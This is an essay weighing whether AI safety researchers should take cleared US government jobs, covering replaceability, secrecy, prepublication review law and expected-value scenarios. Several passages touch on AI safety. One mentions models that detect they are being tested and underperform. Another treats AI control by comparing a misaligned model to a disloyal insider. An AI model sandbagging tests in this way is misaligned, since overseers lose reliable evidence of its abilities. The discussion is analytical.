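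80,000 Hours advises people who expect the most important AI policy decisions within three to five years to start working on AI sooner than it otherwise recommends, for example through fellowships that place experts in Congress and federal agencies. It also advises them to prefer short or part-time master's programmes to doctorates, and adds that people more often overestimate than underestimate how long they need to become useful in AI policy. The Metaculus date of November 2030 falls within that period. A researcher who already understands AI risk would do better to spend a year or two on a fellowship, accepting a clearance if the placement requires one, than to set out to spend ten years qualifying for the kind of post that Anthropic advertises.

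## What does AI safety research lose when a researcher takes a cleared job?

When a safety researcher spends two years in a government job, AI safety research loses the work she would have done outside, minus whatever her replacement does. However talented she is, the field loses little if her old employer hires someone almost as good within a month, but it loses everything she would have produced if the post stays empty or her project closes.

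Suppose a junior researcher does work worth 10 units a year, and her employer takes a month to replace her with someone whose work is worth 9. Over a three-year absence, the field loses just under 4 units. A research lead might do work worth 30 units a year and add 4 to the annual output of each of five juniors, for a total of 50. If her employer takes a year to find a successor whose total contribution is 30 units a year, the field loses 90 units over three years. That is 24 times the loss from the junior's absence, although the lead contributes only five times as much per year. These numbers are invented, but a long vacancy and a weaker successor are both realistic for a senior post.

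If the new lead comes from another safety organisation, that organisation now has a vacancy, so the field's final loss depends on who eventually joins from outside.

### Which researchers are hard to replace

In late 2025 MATS Research, which trains people for careers in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They reported many talented junior applicants but too few senior researchers to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, so when a research lead leaves for an agency, the field loses several training places.

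Junior posts attract many applicants. GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, had 1,300 for its 2026 winter fellowship, according to *a map of work needed to achieve safe ai*. If a fellow left for the NSA, GovAI could probably find a replacement at once. But applicant numbers overstate how easily an employer can replace someone who already works well alone. Even with a thousand applicants, an employer may not be able to quickly replace a researcher who has done three years of good work. The people MATS Research interviewed had little time to train newcomers, and they trusted direct experience of working with a candidate, or a respected colleague's word, far more than credentials.

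Frontier developers can fill some gaps with existing staff. They rely heavily on their own engineers to build safety measures into products, which takes years of industry experience. OpenAI roughly estimates that the work its staff put into safety and alignment grew 77 per cent between January and September 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that this growth came partly from new hires and partly from employees moved from other work. A company that can hire and reassign staff in this way loses less when one safety researcher leaves than a nonprofit with ten staff does.

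Individual researchers also differ enormously in what they achieve. Ngo (2023), in *AGI safety career advice*, calls research "a very heavy-tailed domain", in which most projects and even whole research directions fail. A few people may therefore account for much of the progress. Ngo adds that excellent people seldom feel excellent, because they judge what is normal by their own ability. A researcher considering a cleared job may not know whether she is one of those few, but she could ask her current employer how long her post would stay empty and which projects would stop if she left.

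### How many researchers there are

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author had estimated 400 for 2022. The technical side had been growing by about 21 per cent a year, and at that rate it would reach about 725 by late 2026.

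| Group | Size | Share if 10 leave | Share if 50 leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers, 2025 | 600 | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| Technical researchers, late 2026 (projected) | 725 | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Whole field, 2025 | 1,100 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

The author found organisations with Google searches and an AI research tool, then estimated the staff of each from its website. For non-technical groups, the author also guessed what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety. Readers found both undercounts and overcounts. The author listed 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there counted about 18. The author listed 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, though someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

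The count also misses many academics and Chinese groups. Dedicated safety organisations and funders produced or funded only 150 of 954 AI safety papers in 2026. The shares in the table are therefore probably too high if the field includes everyone who does useful safety research.

MATS paid for a fuller count in spring 2026. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), by the contractor who did the count, leaves the totals to a formal report but explains why they are hard to get right. One funder appeared in a senior position at four organisations, so adding up staff lists would count him four times. Another organisation spends only an estimated 10 to 25 per cent of its money and effort on AI risk.

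At 21 per cent growth, a field of 600 technical researchers adds about 126 a year. If researchers were interchangeable, the field would replace ten departures in about a month and fifty in less than five months. Fellowship programs alone expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, more than three times the 2025 count of technical researchers.

But the newcomers are mostly junior, and the loss depends far more on which researchers leave than on how many. Suppose that 30 of the 600 technical researchers produce half the value of technical research. If ten of those 30 took cleared jobs, the research would lose about a sixth of its value. If ten of the other 570 left, it would lose less than 1 per cent, even if nobody replaced them.

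### How much research she can still do inside

If a cleared employee keeps doing safety research, the field doesn't lose all her work. How much she can do depends first on whether she has the newest models. An evaluator at the NSA may get a model after the developer's own staff but before its other trusted partners. Her colleagues in other offices have to wait until a supplier puts a model on their classified network.

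Politics can also interrupt a cleared researcher's access to AI models, as happened when the Pentagon broke with Anthropic in February 2026. A researcher at a nonprofit could still use Anthropic's models.

Losing access to computing power is a bigger problem for someone who leaves a frontier developer. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used AI agents worth $2,400 a day at the prices customers pay, and EconoTimes gives $23,000 a day for those at the 90th percentile. The median comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. CAISI's budget of about $15 million would buy that much for 25 people and leave nothing for salaries. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, though. Few nonprofits could afford this much computing power either, so a researcher who moves from a nonprofit to an agency may give up very little.

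Secrecy reduces the value of the work she does produce. Other researchers can find mistakes in a published method and build on it, but only people with the right clearance can do this with a classified report. For example, the results of the Energy Department's tests of Claude for nuclear risks are still secret, so no outside researcher can adapt the tests for another danger.

Much private research is closed too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got unusually deep access to Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Safe Superintelligence, a company that has raised $3 billion, appears to have published only a 217-word manifesto and a link for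 job applicants, according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*. The public loses very little knowledge when a researcher leaves a company like that for the NSA, but may lose a lot when one leaves a university.

Even so, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers that important evidence was missing. The NSA's classified hacking test has no outside assessor who could do the same. Rules on what former employees may publish can also delay a paper long after its author has left the job.

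Agency priorities probably take more of a researcher's time away from safety work than any technical obstacle does. Suppose she spends 80 per cent of her time on safety research at a nonprofit but would spend only 30 per cent at an agency, because her manager needs briefings, purchasing advice and tests of current systems. Even with equally good tools, her research output would fall by more than 60 per cent. A new administration can also redirect a whole office, as Trump's did with CAISI in 2025. Companies redirect people as well, but at OpenAI the change moved people towards safety. The company linked the growth in its safety work partly to the aftermath of a July incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

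Her skills may also go out of date. Ngo advises even theoretically minded researchers to work with models regularly and write code. 80,000 Hours' *AI security* warns that work in that field won't always stay useful for long because AI changes so quickly. Some teams at frontier developers told MATS Research that their processes had "completely changed" in three years, about the length of one government tour plus the wait for a TS/SCI clearance. An evaluator who tests new models every month would keep up, but someone who spent those three years on policy memos would probably need months of retraining before she could lead research again.

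### What agencies know that outsiders don't

Some research is best done in government because agencies hold secret information about weapons, espionage and foreign AI. A researcher who can't see that information may test for the wrong danger. The nuclear classifier for Claude is the clearest example so far.

Knowledge of espionage could matter to more researchers. 80,000 Hours points out that most leaders in AI safety know a lot about AI but have little hands-on security experience, and it lists knowing what hostile states can do among the most useful skills. Someone who had studied real thefts would have a better idea of which defences around a model's weights an intelligence service would attack first.

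That knowledge could also help with AI control, the study of how to stop a model from doing harm even if it has goals its developers did not intend. A misaligned model could behave somewhat like a human attacker, and intelligence agencies have spent decades trying to catch disloyal employees. The analogy is limited because a model can work much faster than a person and may have wider access to internal systems. Still, a control researcher might learn more from two years with counterintelligence officers than from two more years with people who already think like her.

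Secret data are less useful for interpretability, which studies how neural networks work internally, and for mathematical theories of alignment. A researcher in either field needs models, computing power and good colleagues, and an agency is unlikely to give her better ones. She would give up much of her research for information that has little bearing on it.

Governance researchers have a different reason to take a cleared job, which is to learn how government institutions work. Employers told MATS Research that many technically strong candidates lack this knowledge, and that much of it comes only from direct experience. But the interviews covered fewer governance roles than technical ones, and an unclassified placement could teach most of the same things.

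Some government research reaches the public, such as CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models. But officials ordered a pause in CAISI's public reports in June 2026, which makes public access to this work less dependable.

### The British comparison

A safety researcher can work for a government without leaving the field, as people at the UK AI Security Institute do. In the 2025 count, the institute had 50 technical staff, more than any other organisation on the technical list, including Anthropic with 40. Another 25 people at the institute worked on governance, bringing its share of the whole field to about 7 per cent. Its funding in 2026 was a little under $90 million. CAISI had 10 people in the 2025 count.

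The institute also shares much more of its work. Some of its findings appear in developers' system cards, and its testing software, Inspect, is open source, so university groups can use it too. 80,000 Hours lists both the institute, which is part of government, and nonprofits such as Redwood Research as places to work on AI control. A control researcher who moved from Redwood to the institute could continue similar work, so the field would lose very little.

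Research in an American cleared job therefore suffers more from secrecy, a small budget and the agency's other priorities than from public employment itself. The British institute isn't completely open either, since companies decide which of its findings appear in their system cards. It is also a poor substitute for someone who wants to work on a future American project, because working in London wouldn't give her a US clearance or colleagues in the US agencies.

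### What changes when AI agents do the research

AI agents now do a growing share of the work that the field would lose. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measured how much coding agents were speeding up its own research. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

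Results varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that required watching training runs for problems, but at only 25 per cent of those that required writing code to run finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better delegation, although that also saves researchers time.

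Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude led. That share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August 2026, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervised.

AI agents can make a researcher's departure a smaller or larger loss to the field, depending on the work she does. Suppose a project takes 10 hours of judgement and 30 hours of routine work. If agents finish 46 per cent of the routine work and people spend 5 extra hours checking the agents' work, the project needs about 31 human hours instead of 40. A lead who does all the human work herself can now finish 28 per cent more projects in the same time, so the field loses more research if she leaves. An assistant who did only the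 routine work now has about 16 hours of it per project instead of 30, so the field can spare her more easily.

The people MATS Research interviewed expected much the same. They said senior engineers get far more out of AI tools, because juniors often accept bad code without noticing. They expected demand for juniors who carry out other people's experiments to fall within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations thought people who create new lines of research would become more valuable within two years. These are the impressions of 23 interviewees, gathered almost a year before OpenAI's latest figures, but the figures make the forecast look more plausible.

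In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 per cent of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, The Rundown AI reports. Safety research may be harder to hand over to agents, though. Agents do best on tasks with a clear goal that a computer can check, and finding out whether a model is deceiving us isn't one of them. An ordinary safety researcher may therefore stay valuable longer than an ordinary researcher who works on making models more capable.

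It is unclear how long human judgement will stay ahead of AI's. OpenAI's researchers said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last. If agents can choose good research directions by 2029, a research lead who joined a government agency in 2027 would miss only about two years in which her judgement was still scarce. But those would be very productive years, and if she stayed, she might also help decide how far to trust the agents that took over this work.

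Somebody will still have to check what the agents produce. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians can catch such errors with formal proofs, but most claims about whether a model is safe have no formal proof, so a mistake could go unnoticed for much longer. The field loses the most when the experienced researchers most likely to catch such mistakes take cleared jobs.

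## What can a cleared employee no longer say in public?

An employee of an AI company who believes its models are dangerous can resign and say so the same day. Jacob Coxon did that in September 2026, when he left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. If he had worked at the NSA, he would have been required for the rest of his life to show the government much of what he wanted to publish about his work. Cleared employees accept this restriction whether or not the government ever launches an AGI project.

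### Limits that end with the job

Under the Hatch Act, federal employees may not campaign for a party or candidate at work. Employees of the NSA, the CIA and several other security agencies may not campaign in their free time either, although they can still vote, donate and give their opinions. An essay on AI risk doesn't count as campaigning, so the restriction matters mainly if AI becomes an election issue. If a Senate candidate promised to pause AI development, an NSA analyst could donate to the candidate but couldn't help write the candidate's AI policy.

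A 2014 directive bars employees of the intelligence agencies from discussing intelligence matters with journalists without permission, even if the information is unclassified. The First Amendment is little help to an employee who wants to publish work she did on the job, because the Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that it doesn't protect public employees from discipline for statements they make as part of their duties.

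Agencies also watch their staff closely. Anne Neuberger, the NSA's chief risk officer after Edward Snowden's leaks, described "extensive monitoring for anomalous activity" in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). The NSA began requiring two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks. These measures are meant to catch spies and leakers, but they may also make an employee hesitate to email an old colleague at a safety nonprofit.

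### What she signs for life

Everyone who gets a clearance signs an agreement never to disclose classified information without permission. Anyone unsure whether a fact is classified must ask an official before revealing it. A person who breaks the agreement can lose their clearance and go to prison. In 2018 a court sentenced Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, to more than five years for leaking one report on Russian election interference. Defendants in such cases cannot use the public's need to know as a defence.

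People with access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) sign another agreement, which requires them to submit their writing to the government for review before publishing it. This prepublication review covers anything that contains SCI, describes the activities that produce SCI or might be derived from SCI. Some agencies have broader rules. The requirement applies to books, including novels, and to speeches and blog posts. Former NSA employees also have to submit their CVs.

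These rules would not usually cover an essay on interpretability that uses only published research. They apply most strongly to what the author learned inside the agency, which is also what readers would most want her to write about.

### How one essay goes through review

Suppose a former NSA evaluator writes an essay arguing that the government's classified hacking test misses some dangerous models. She has to submit the essay to the NSA for review because it describes the agency's secret work, and she can't show the draft to an editor until the NSA clears it.

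The reviewers are supposed to remove classified information and leave her opinions alone. She could probably keep a passage explaining that models sometimes detect that they are being tested and underperform, since researchers have published a lot about this. She could also keep her view that the NSA director shouldn't both set the threshold and decide which models meet it, because the president's order is public. But the reviewers would remove the sentence saying that a particular model scored just below the threshold and then did far better after brief training. Even if a newspaper had already published the leaked result, she couldn't confirm it, because a leak doesn't declassify it.

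The cleared essay would still make her argument, but without her best evidence. Readers would have to take her word that the test fails, and officials who disagreed could call her uninformed without answering the example she had cut.

Under the SCI agreement, the government is supposed to respond within 30 working days. Short articles can take less time, but books often take much longer. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA analyst, waited about eleven months for the agency to clear one of his books.

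If she objects to a cut, she can appeal within the agency and then go to federal court. A judge can decide whether the information is properly classified, but usually gives a lot of weight to the agency's explanation. The NSA might also replace the test her essay is about before the court rules.

### The two leading cases

The main precedent is the US Supreme Court's *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968 and signed a promise not to publish anything about the agency or "intelligence activities generally" without the agency's approval. After he left, he published *Decent Interval*, a book about the CIA in South Vietnam, without submitting it for approval. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information.

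Snepp lost anyway, 6 to 3, according to MTSU's account of *Snepp v. United States*. The majority held that he had violated a position of trust by denying the CIA the chance to check the book, regardless of what it contained. It gave the government all his profits from the book, including about $60,000 in advances, and upheld an order that he submit future writing for review. The CIA's director had testified that foreign sources had stopped working with the agency because they feared it couldn't keep their secrets.

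Justice Stevens, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the agreement existed to protect secrets, and the government had conceded that Snepp revealed none. He also pointed out that no statute authorised seizing the profits. His argument about the penalty is strong, but the majority reasonably defended the need for review on the grounds that an author can't always tell which harmless-looking detail would expose a source.

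Seizing profits deters someone who writes a bestseller more than someone who posts a free essay. For a safety researcher, the order to submit future work probably matters more than the loss of profits, because violating a court order can lead to further penalties. The majority said that if the CIA and an author couldn't agree on cuts, the agency would have to ask a court to stop publication. That protects a determined author with a good lawyer, but most people will accept the cuts.

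In 2019 five former officials, including Goodman, challenged the review systems of the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. They argued that the rules were unclear about what authors had to submit and gave officials "sweeping discretion to suppress speech", according to Justia's *Civil Rights Opinion Summaries*. The Fourth Circuit affirmed the dismissal of their suit in *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), finding the systems reasonable and clear enough about what authors must submit and what reviewers can cut. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

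An author can still challenge a particular cut, but *Edgar* makes it very hard to challenge the prepublication review system as a whole. The Fourth Circuit, which decided the case, covers Maryland and Virginia, where the NSA and the CIA are based. A researcher who joins either agency should assume that she will have to submit her writing for review for the rest of her life.

### Posts with lighter duties

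Many government AI jobs restrict speech much less, and the differences after an employee leaves are large:

| Post | Must a former employee submit her writing? |
|---|---|
| CAISI or Treasury post without a clearance | No |
| Civilian agency post with a Secret clearance | Usually not, but she must ask if unsure whether a fact is classified |
| Defense Department post | Yes, if she uses department information |
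| NSA or other post with SCI access | Yes, if it touches on SCI or the work that produces it |
| CIA post | Yes, for anything about the CIA or intelligence |

Someone without a clearance still can't publish everything. A CAISI evaluator sees companies' trade secrets, which the law forbids her to reveal, and she needs her managers' approval to publish official results. But if she resigned, she could write that the centre's tests were poor without sending the draft to anyone. For someone who wants to help the government and keep speaking publicly, an unclassified post is a much better choice.

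### What speaking out achieved in 2026

Coxon was not a senior figure. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reported that he had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He told Axios that he had spent only four months at Anthropic and left two months before his shares would have vested. His announcement on 8 September passed 115 million views within about a day. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but feared that competition would force it to.

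Coxon's post contained no secret evidence. According to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), he said that both companies cared more about beating rivals than about safety and that some people building AI thought it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. Readers took this seriously largely because of where he had worked.

Politicians responded quickly. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty.

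Most resignations get far less attention. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post with earlier ones. Jan Leike, who was much more senior, drew 6.1 million views when he left OpenAI in 2024 with a very similar warning. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's timing made the difference, since the public had turned against data centres earlier in the year, and warns that a huge audience is not evidence that a claim is true. A researcher who speaks out will probably reach an audience closer in size to Sharma's than to Coxon's.

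If timing matters so much, a long review is a serious disadvantage. Joe Benton, who had recently left Anthropic's safety team, published an essay supporting Coxon three days after the post. If a former NSA evaluator had submitted a similar piece about her own work for review on 9 September, she could have waited until 22 October for an answer. By then Trump and the companies had signed their accord and the Super Intelligence Force had held its first meeting.

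David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, left the company in early October after three and a half years. He argued in The Atlantic that its culture was broken. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his claim that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as systems become more capable. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to improve its safety measures.

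Robinson criticized how an institution works, based on years inside it. A former NSA employee could criticize the agency in the same way, but its reviewers would read her essay before she published it.

A few days later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded employees to quit. He conceded that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public. But he thought their safety work wasn't slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

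Bengio's essay makes a stronger case for leaving an AI developer than for joining a security agency. He doubted that governments would regulate in time and invited people to join nonprofits such as his own, LawZero. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. A researcher who took a cleared job would escape the commercial pressure he described, but would find it harder to join him in warning the public.

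It is too early to tell what the attention changed. The accord came three weeks after Coxon's post, but AI models had also been breaking into real systems that summer, which gave the White House a reason to act anyway. By the autumn, public pressure had produced promises and a planned bill, neither of which requires a company to slow down.

### How free company employees are

Company employees are not entirely free to speak either. They sign confidentiality agreements, and a company can sue someone who reveals its trade secrets. Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing employees promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people at the company who tried to publish research on AGI risks. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety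 researchers in 2026 over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information.

Even so, some employees have criticised their companies without leaving. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. An NSA division chief who said in public that the agency had no plan for controlling its AI systems would probably soon lose her job.

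The penalties are also very different. A company can fire an employee or sue her for damages, but it can't normally make her submit everything she writes about it for review for the rest of her life, and it can't send her to prison for criticising it. In *Snepp*, Stevens compared the CIA's agreement to a private employee's promise not to compete with a former employer. The majority rejected the comparison because the CIA has a legal duty to protect its sources.

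### Reporting a danger through official channels

Under a 1998 law, a cleared employee can report an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or a violation of the law involving classified information, to her agency's inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the report is credible, and the head of the agency then has 7 days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. Other rules forbid her managers to punish her for reporting, although she may struggle to prove that a missed promotion was retaliation.

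The law's definition of an "urgent concern" excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters", which is a problem for anyone worried about AI risk. A cleared employee might have an urgent concern if her managers falsified a test result or put a model on a classified network after it failed a required test. But if she thought the government was letting companies race towards a disaster, an inspector general would probably call that a policy disagreement. Coxon's warning was mostly of this kind.

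A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives company employees a reporting route better suited to AI safety. Employees who handle the most serious risks at a frontier developer can report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general or federal authorities, even if the company has broken no other rule. The law doesn't protect someone who goes straight to a newspaper either. But a developer's employee can usually warn the public in general terms and report the confidential details only to the authorities, whereas a cleared employee may need permission even for the general warning.

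### The case for private advice

A cleared official gives up public speech partly to gain influence in private. Policy staff in Washington succeed by earning the trust of a small group of people, and those who might take a disagreement to the press soon stop getting invited to meetings. Persuading the NSA director to lower the threshold for covered models may do more for safety than publishing a post that gets a million views.

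The nuclear classifier is some evidence for this, since no public campaign could have produced it. But the private advice with the largest known effect in 2026 was a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, which led to the ban on Anthropic's models. Access to powerful people matters, but a junior or mid-level cleared job often doesn't provide it.

Former officials may also get more respect than former company employees, especially from politicians who care about defence. Mark Beall, for example, can call for preparation for AGI with the authority of someone who worked at the Pentagon. But no study seems to compare how audiences respond to the two groups, and senators from both main political camps answered Coxon, who had never worked in government. Having worked at a frontier developer may be the stronger credential for speaking about what its models can do.

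A person can also try to do both, by serving for a few years and then speaking publicly. This works best if she wants to share general lessons about how agencies make decisions, which reviewers have little reason to cut, and works badly if she needs to tell people about a test result.

### Secrecy as a danger in itself

Some people in AI safety consider the secrecy worse than a personal inconvenience. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, guesses that a new capability typically exists for three to nine months before a company announces it. He expects companies to hide AGI for longer, because they will fear provoking a public backlash and making rivals race harder. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for judging whether the system was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings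 to take seriously.

Kokotajlo thinks this group could easily convince itself that a misaligned system was safe. Even if the system worked as intended, the group would have enormous power over everyone else. A company would also have a reason to tell the president early, because a president who was already keeping the secret would see a whistleblower as a traitor. Government involvement would then make it harder for anyone to raise the alarm.

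He used to believe that openness would intensify the race, but now thinks that rivals will race about as hard either way and that China will learn most of the secrets through spying. He points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. He wants companies to keep their models' weights secure but publish what their best internal systems can do. He also wants them to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access and let employees criticise the company's safety arguments without prior approval.

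China might still learn something useful from these disclosures that its spies had missed, and Kokotajlo admits that openness carries this kind of risk. His case that openness would improve safety is stronger than his case that it would spread power more widely. One reader replied that publicity wouldn't spread power, because the government could take control of the system once it understood what was at stake. But outside experts could find a mistake that a few dozen insiders had missed, even if they had no say in who controlled the system.

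The argument also applies if companies keep building the most advanced AI. Benton came to a similar view after working at Anthropic as a researcher, and warned in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. Benton planned to join METR to work on independent checks.

A cleared official who agrees with Kokotajlo could push for more openness from inside, for instance by asking the NSA to publish an unclassified summary of each test it runs on a frontier model. If her managers refused, she might not be able to tell anyone outside what the summary would have shown.

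## Does a cleared career pay off in several futures or only one?

A researcher who gives up some of her research and much of her freedom to speak may still gain more than she loses if a government AGI project starts while she is in a position to influence it. How likely the project must be to justify the choice depends on how much she would gain if it starts and lose if it doesn't.

Let p be the chance of a government project. If it comes, the cleared career achieves G more than outside research would have. If it doesn't, the career achieves L less. On average, the cleared career is better by:

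pG − (1 − p)L

The two careers are equally good when pG = (1 − p)L. Solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p* = L / (L + G)

The cleared career has a higher expected value than outside research if, and only if, the chance of a project is above p*.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Outside research is worth 5 units without a project but only 3 with one, because the people running the project might ignore much of what outsiders publish. A cleared career is worth 12 with a project, so G is 12 − 3 = 9.

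The loss depends on what the job involves. An evaluator who spends much of her time on safety might achieve 3.5 units without a project. L is then 1.5, and p* is 1.5/10.5, or 14 per cent. Someone who mostly writes briefings and purchasing advice might achieve 1 unit. L is then 4, and p* is 4/13, or 31 per cent. If the job is worth more than 5 units without a project, it is the better choice in both futures, so the decision doesn't depend on a forecast.

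More people may be in that last position than the numbers indicate, because the 5 units should count only what the field would lose without her. For an easily replaced junior, that loss might be only 1 unit, so even the 3.5-unit job would be better than her present one, which is why the forecast matters most to people who are hard to replace.

### Being in the right post when the project starts

So far the example has assumed, generously, that she will hold a relevant post when the project begins. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports a workshop estimate of a 46 per cent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project. If she works at the NSA and has a 65 per cent chance of still being there and being chosen, her overall chance of holding a relevant post is about 30 per cent.

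If she misses out, suppose she achieves 3 units, the same as an outside researcher. Her expected value with a project is then 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 3, or 5.7 units. G falls from 9 to 2.7, and the break-even probabilities rise sharply:

| Value of the cleared job without a project | p* if she is sure of a relevant post | p* if she has a 30% chance of one |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 units | 14% | 36% |
| 1 unit | 31% | 60% |

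At the workshop's average forecast of 34 per cent, both jobs are worth taking if she is sure of a relevant post, but neither is if she has a 30 per cent chance of one. In the second case, the better job falls just short, with an expected value of 4.25 units against 4.32 for outside research. All four thresholds lie inside the participants' average range of 11 to 61 per cent, so the forecast alone can't settle the question if she takes that uncertainty seriously. Giving some weight to the much lower Metaculus forecast produces a fairer range of 10 to 35 per cent, and both thresholds in the right-hand column lie above it.

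Her chance of a relevant post matters about as much as the chance of a project, and she has more influence over it. If the chance of a project is 34 per cent, the 3.5-unit job is worth taking if her chance of a relevant post is above 32 per cent, and the 1-unit job only if it is above 86 per cent. If the chance of a project is 20 per cent, the 3.5-unit job is worth taking only if her chance of a post is above 67 per cent, and the 1-unit job is never worth taking.

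Early entry is less valuable if people outside the government can also join the project, and in most of the workshop's scenarios company staff would build the model. If a researcher who stayed at a frontier developer had a 10 per cent chance of a relevant post, the cleared career would raise her chance by only 20 percentage points. G would fall to 1.8, and the thresholds would rise to 45 and 69 per cent. If her chance was 30 per cent in either place, G would be zero and no forecast could justify the move.

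The 12 units are disputable too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls a US national project "reckless and dangerous" and rates it high on three of four core risks, although it acknowledges that such a project could put safeguards in place centrally. If an insider mostly helped a dangerous project go faster, her work might be worth only 6 units, or it might do net harm. If it were worth 6 units and she had a 30 per cent chance of a post, the better job's threshold would be 63 per cent. But one competent objector could also do the most good in a reckless project. The value of her work therefore depends on whether she would have the authority to delay something, which a junior employee usually lacks.

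### Five futures instead of two

"No project" covers very different futures, and a cleared official would have much more to do in some than in others. A project could also take more than one form. Five futures cover most of the possibilities:

- **State laboratory:** government managers run the research, perhaps after nationalising a company.
- **State-led consortium:** companies build the model under contract and officials direct them.
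- **Licensed private development:** companies need official approval to train or release the most capable models.
- **Lightly governed private development:** companies make those decisions, with some voluntary testing.
- **International agreement:** governments limit how capable AI may become and check that others comply.

The table scores four careers from 1 (little value) to 5 (great value) in each future. The scores are judgements and use a different scale from the units above.

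| Future | Long cleared career | Two-year tour | Unclassified policy post | Job at a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laboratory | 5: already trusted, perhaps senior | 3: can return quickly for a while, but has little rank | 2: can influence funding and oversight, but not daily work | 3: the laboratory needs her skills but must vet her |
| State-led consortium | 4: supervises the companies and checks their tests | 3: understands both sides but leads neither | 2: helps with public terms, rarely sees the model | 4: her colleagues build the model |
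| Licensed private development | 3: runs secret tests, if her agency keeps that job | 3: can use what she learned about testing at a company or nonprofit | 4: helps write the rules | 3: prepares the evidence that regulators judge |
| Lightly governed private development | 1: mostly helps agencies adopt models that others control | 2: returns to research after a short absence | 2: has few rules to write, but can argue for more | 4: works closest to training and release decisions |
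| International agreement | 4: uses secret intelligence to check compliance | 3: knows roughly what spies can detect | 4: helps negotiate terms and turn them into law | 2: can advise on detection, but much of her work stops |

By these scores, the long cleared career is the best choice in one future, the state laboratory. It ties for first in the consortium and under an international agreement. It comes last when companies develop AI with little government control, which is closest to the current situation.

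The average depends on how likely each future is. The state laboratory has a 10 per cent chance in the high-project case below and a 3 per cent chance in the low-project case. The corresponding figures are 25 and 7 per cent for the consortium, 25 and 35 for licensing, 35 and 45 for light governance, and 5 and 10 for an agreement. Only the combined chance of a project, whether state laboratory or consortium (35 or 10 per cent), comes from the range of forecasts, and the rest of the breakdown is a guess.

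| Career | Average score, 35% chance of a project | Average score, 10% chance of a project |
|---|---|---|
| Long cleared career | 2.80 | 2.33 |
| Two-year tour | 2.65 | 2.55 |
| Unclassified policy post | 2.60 | 2.90 |
| Job at a frontier developer | 3.55 | 3.42 |

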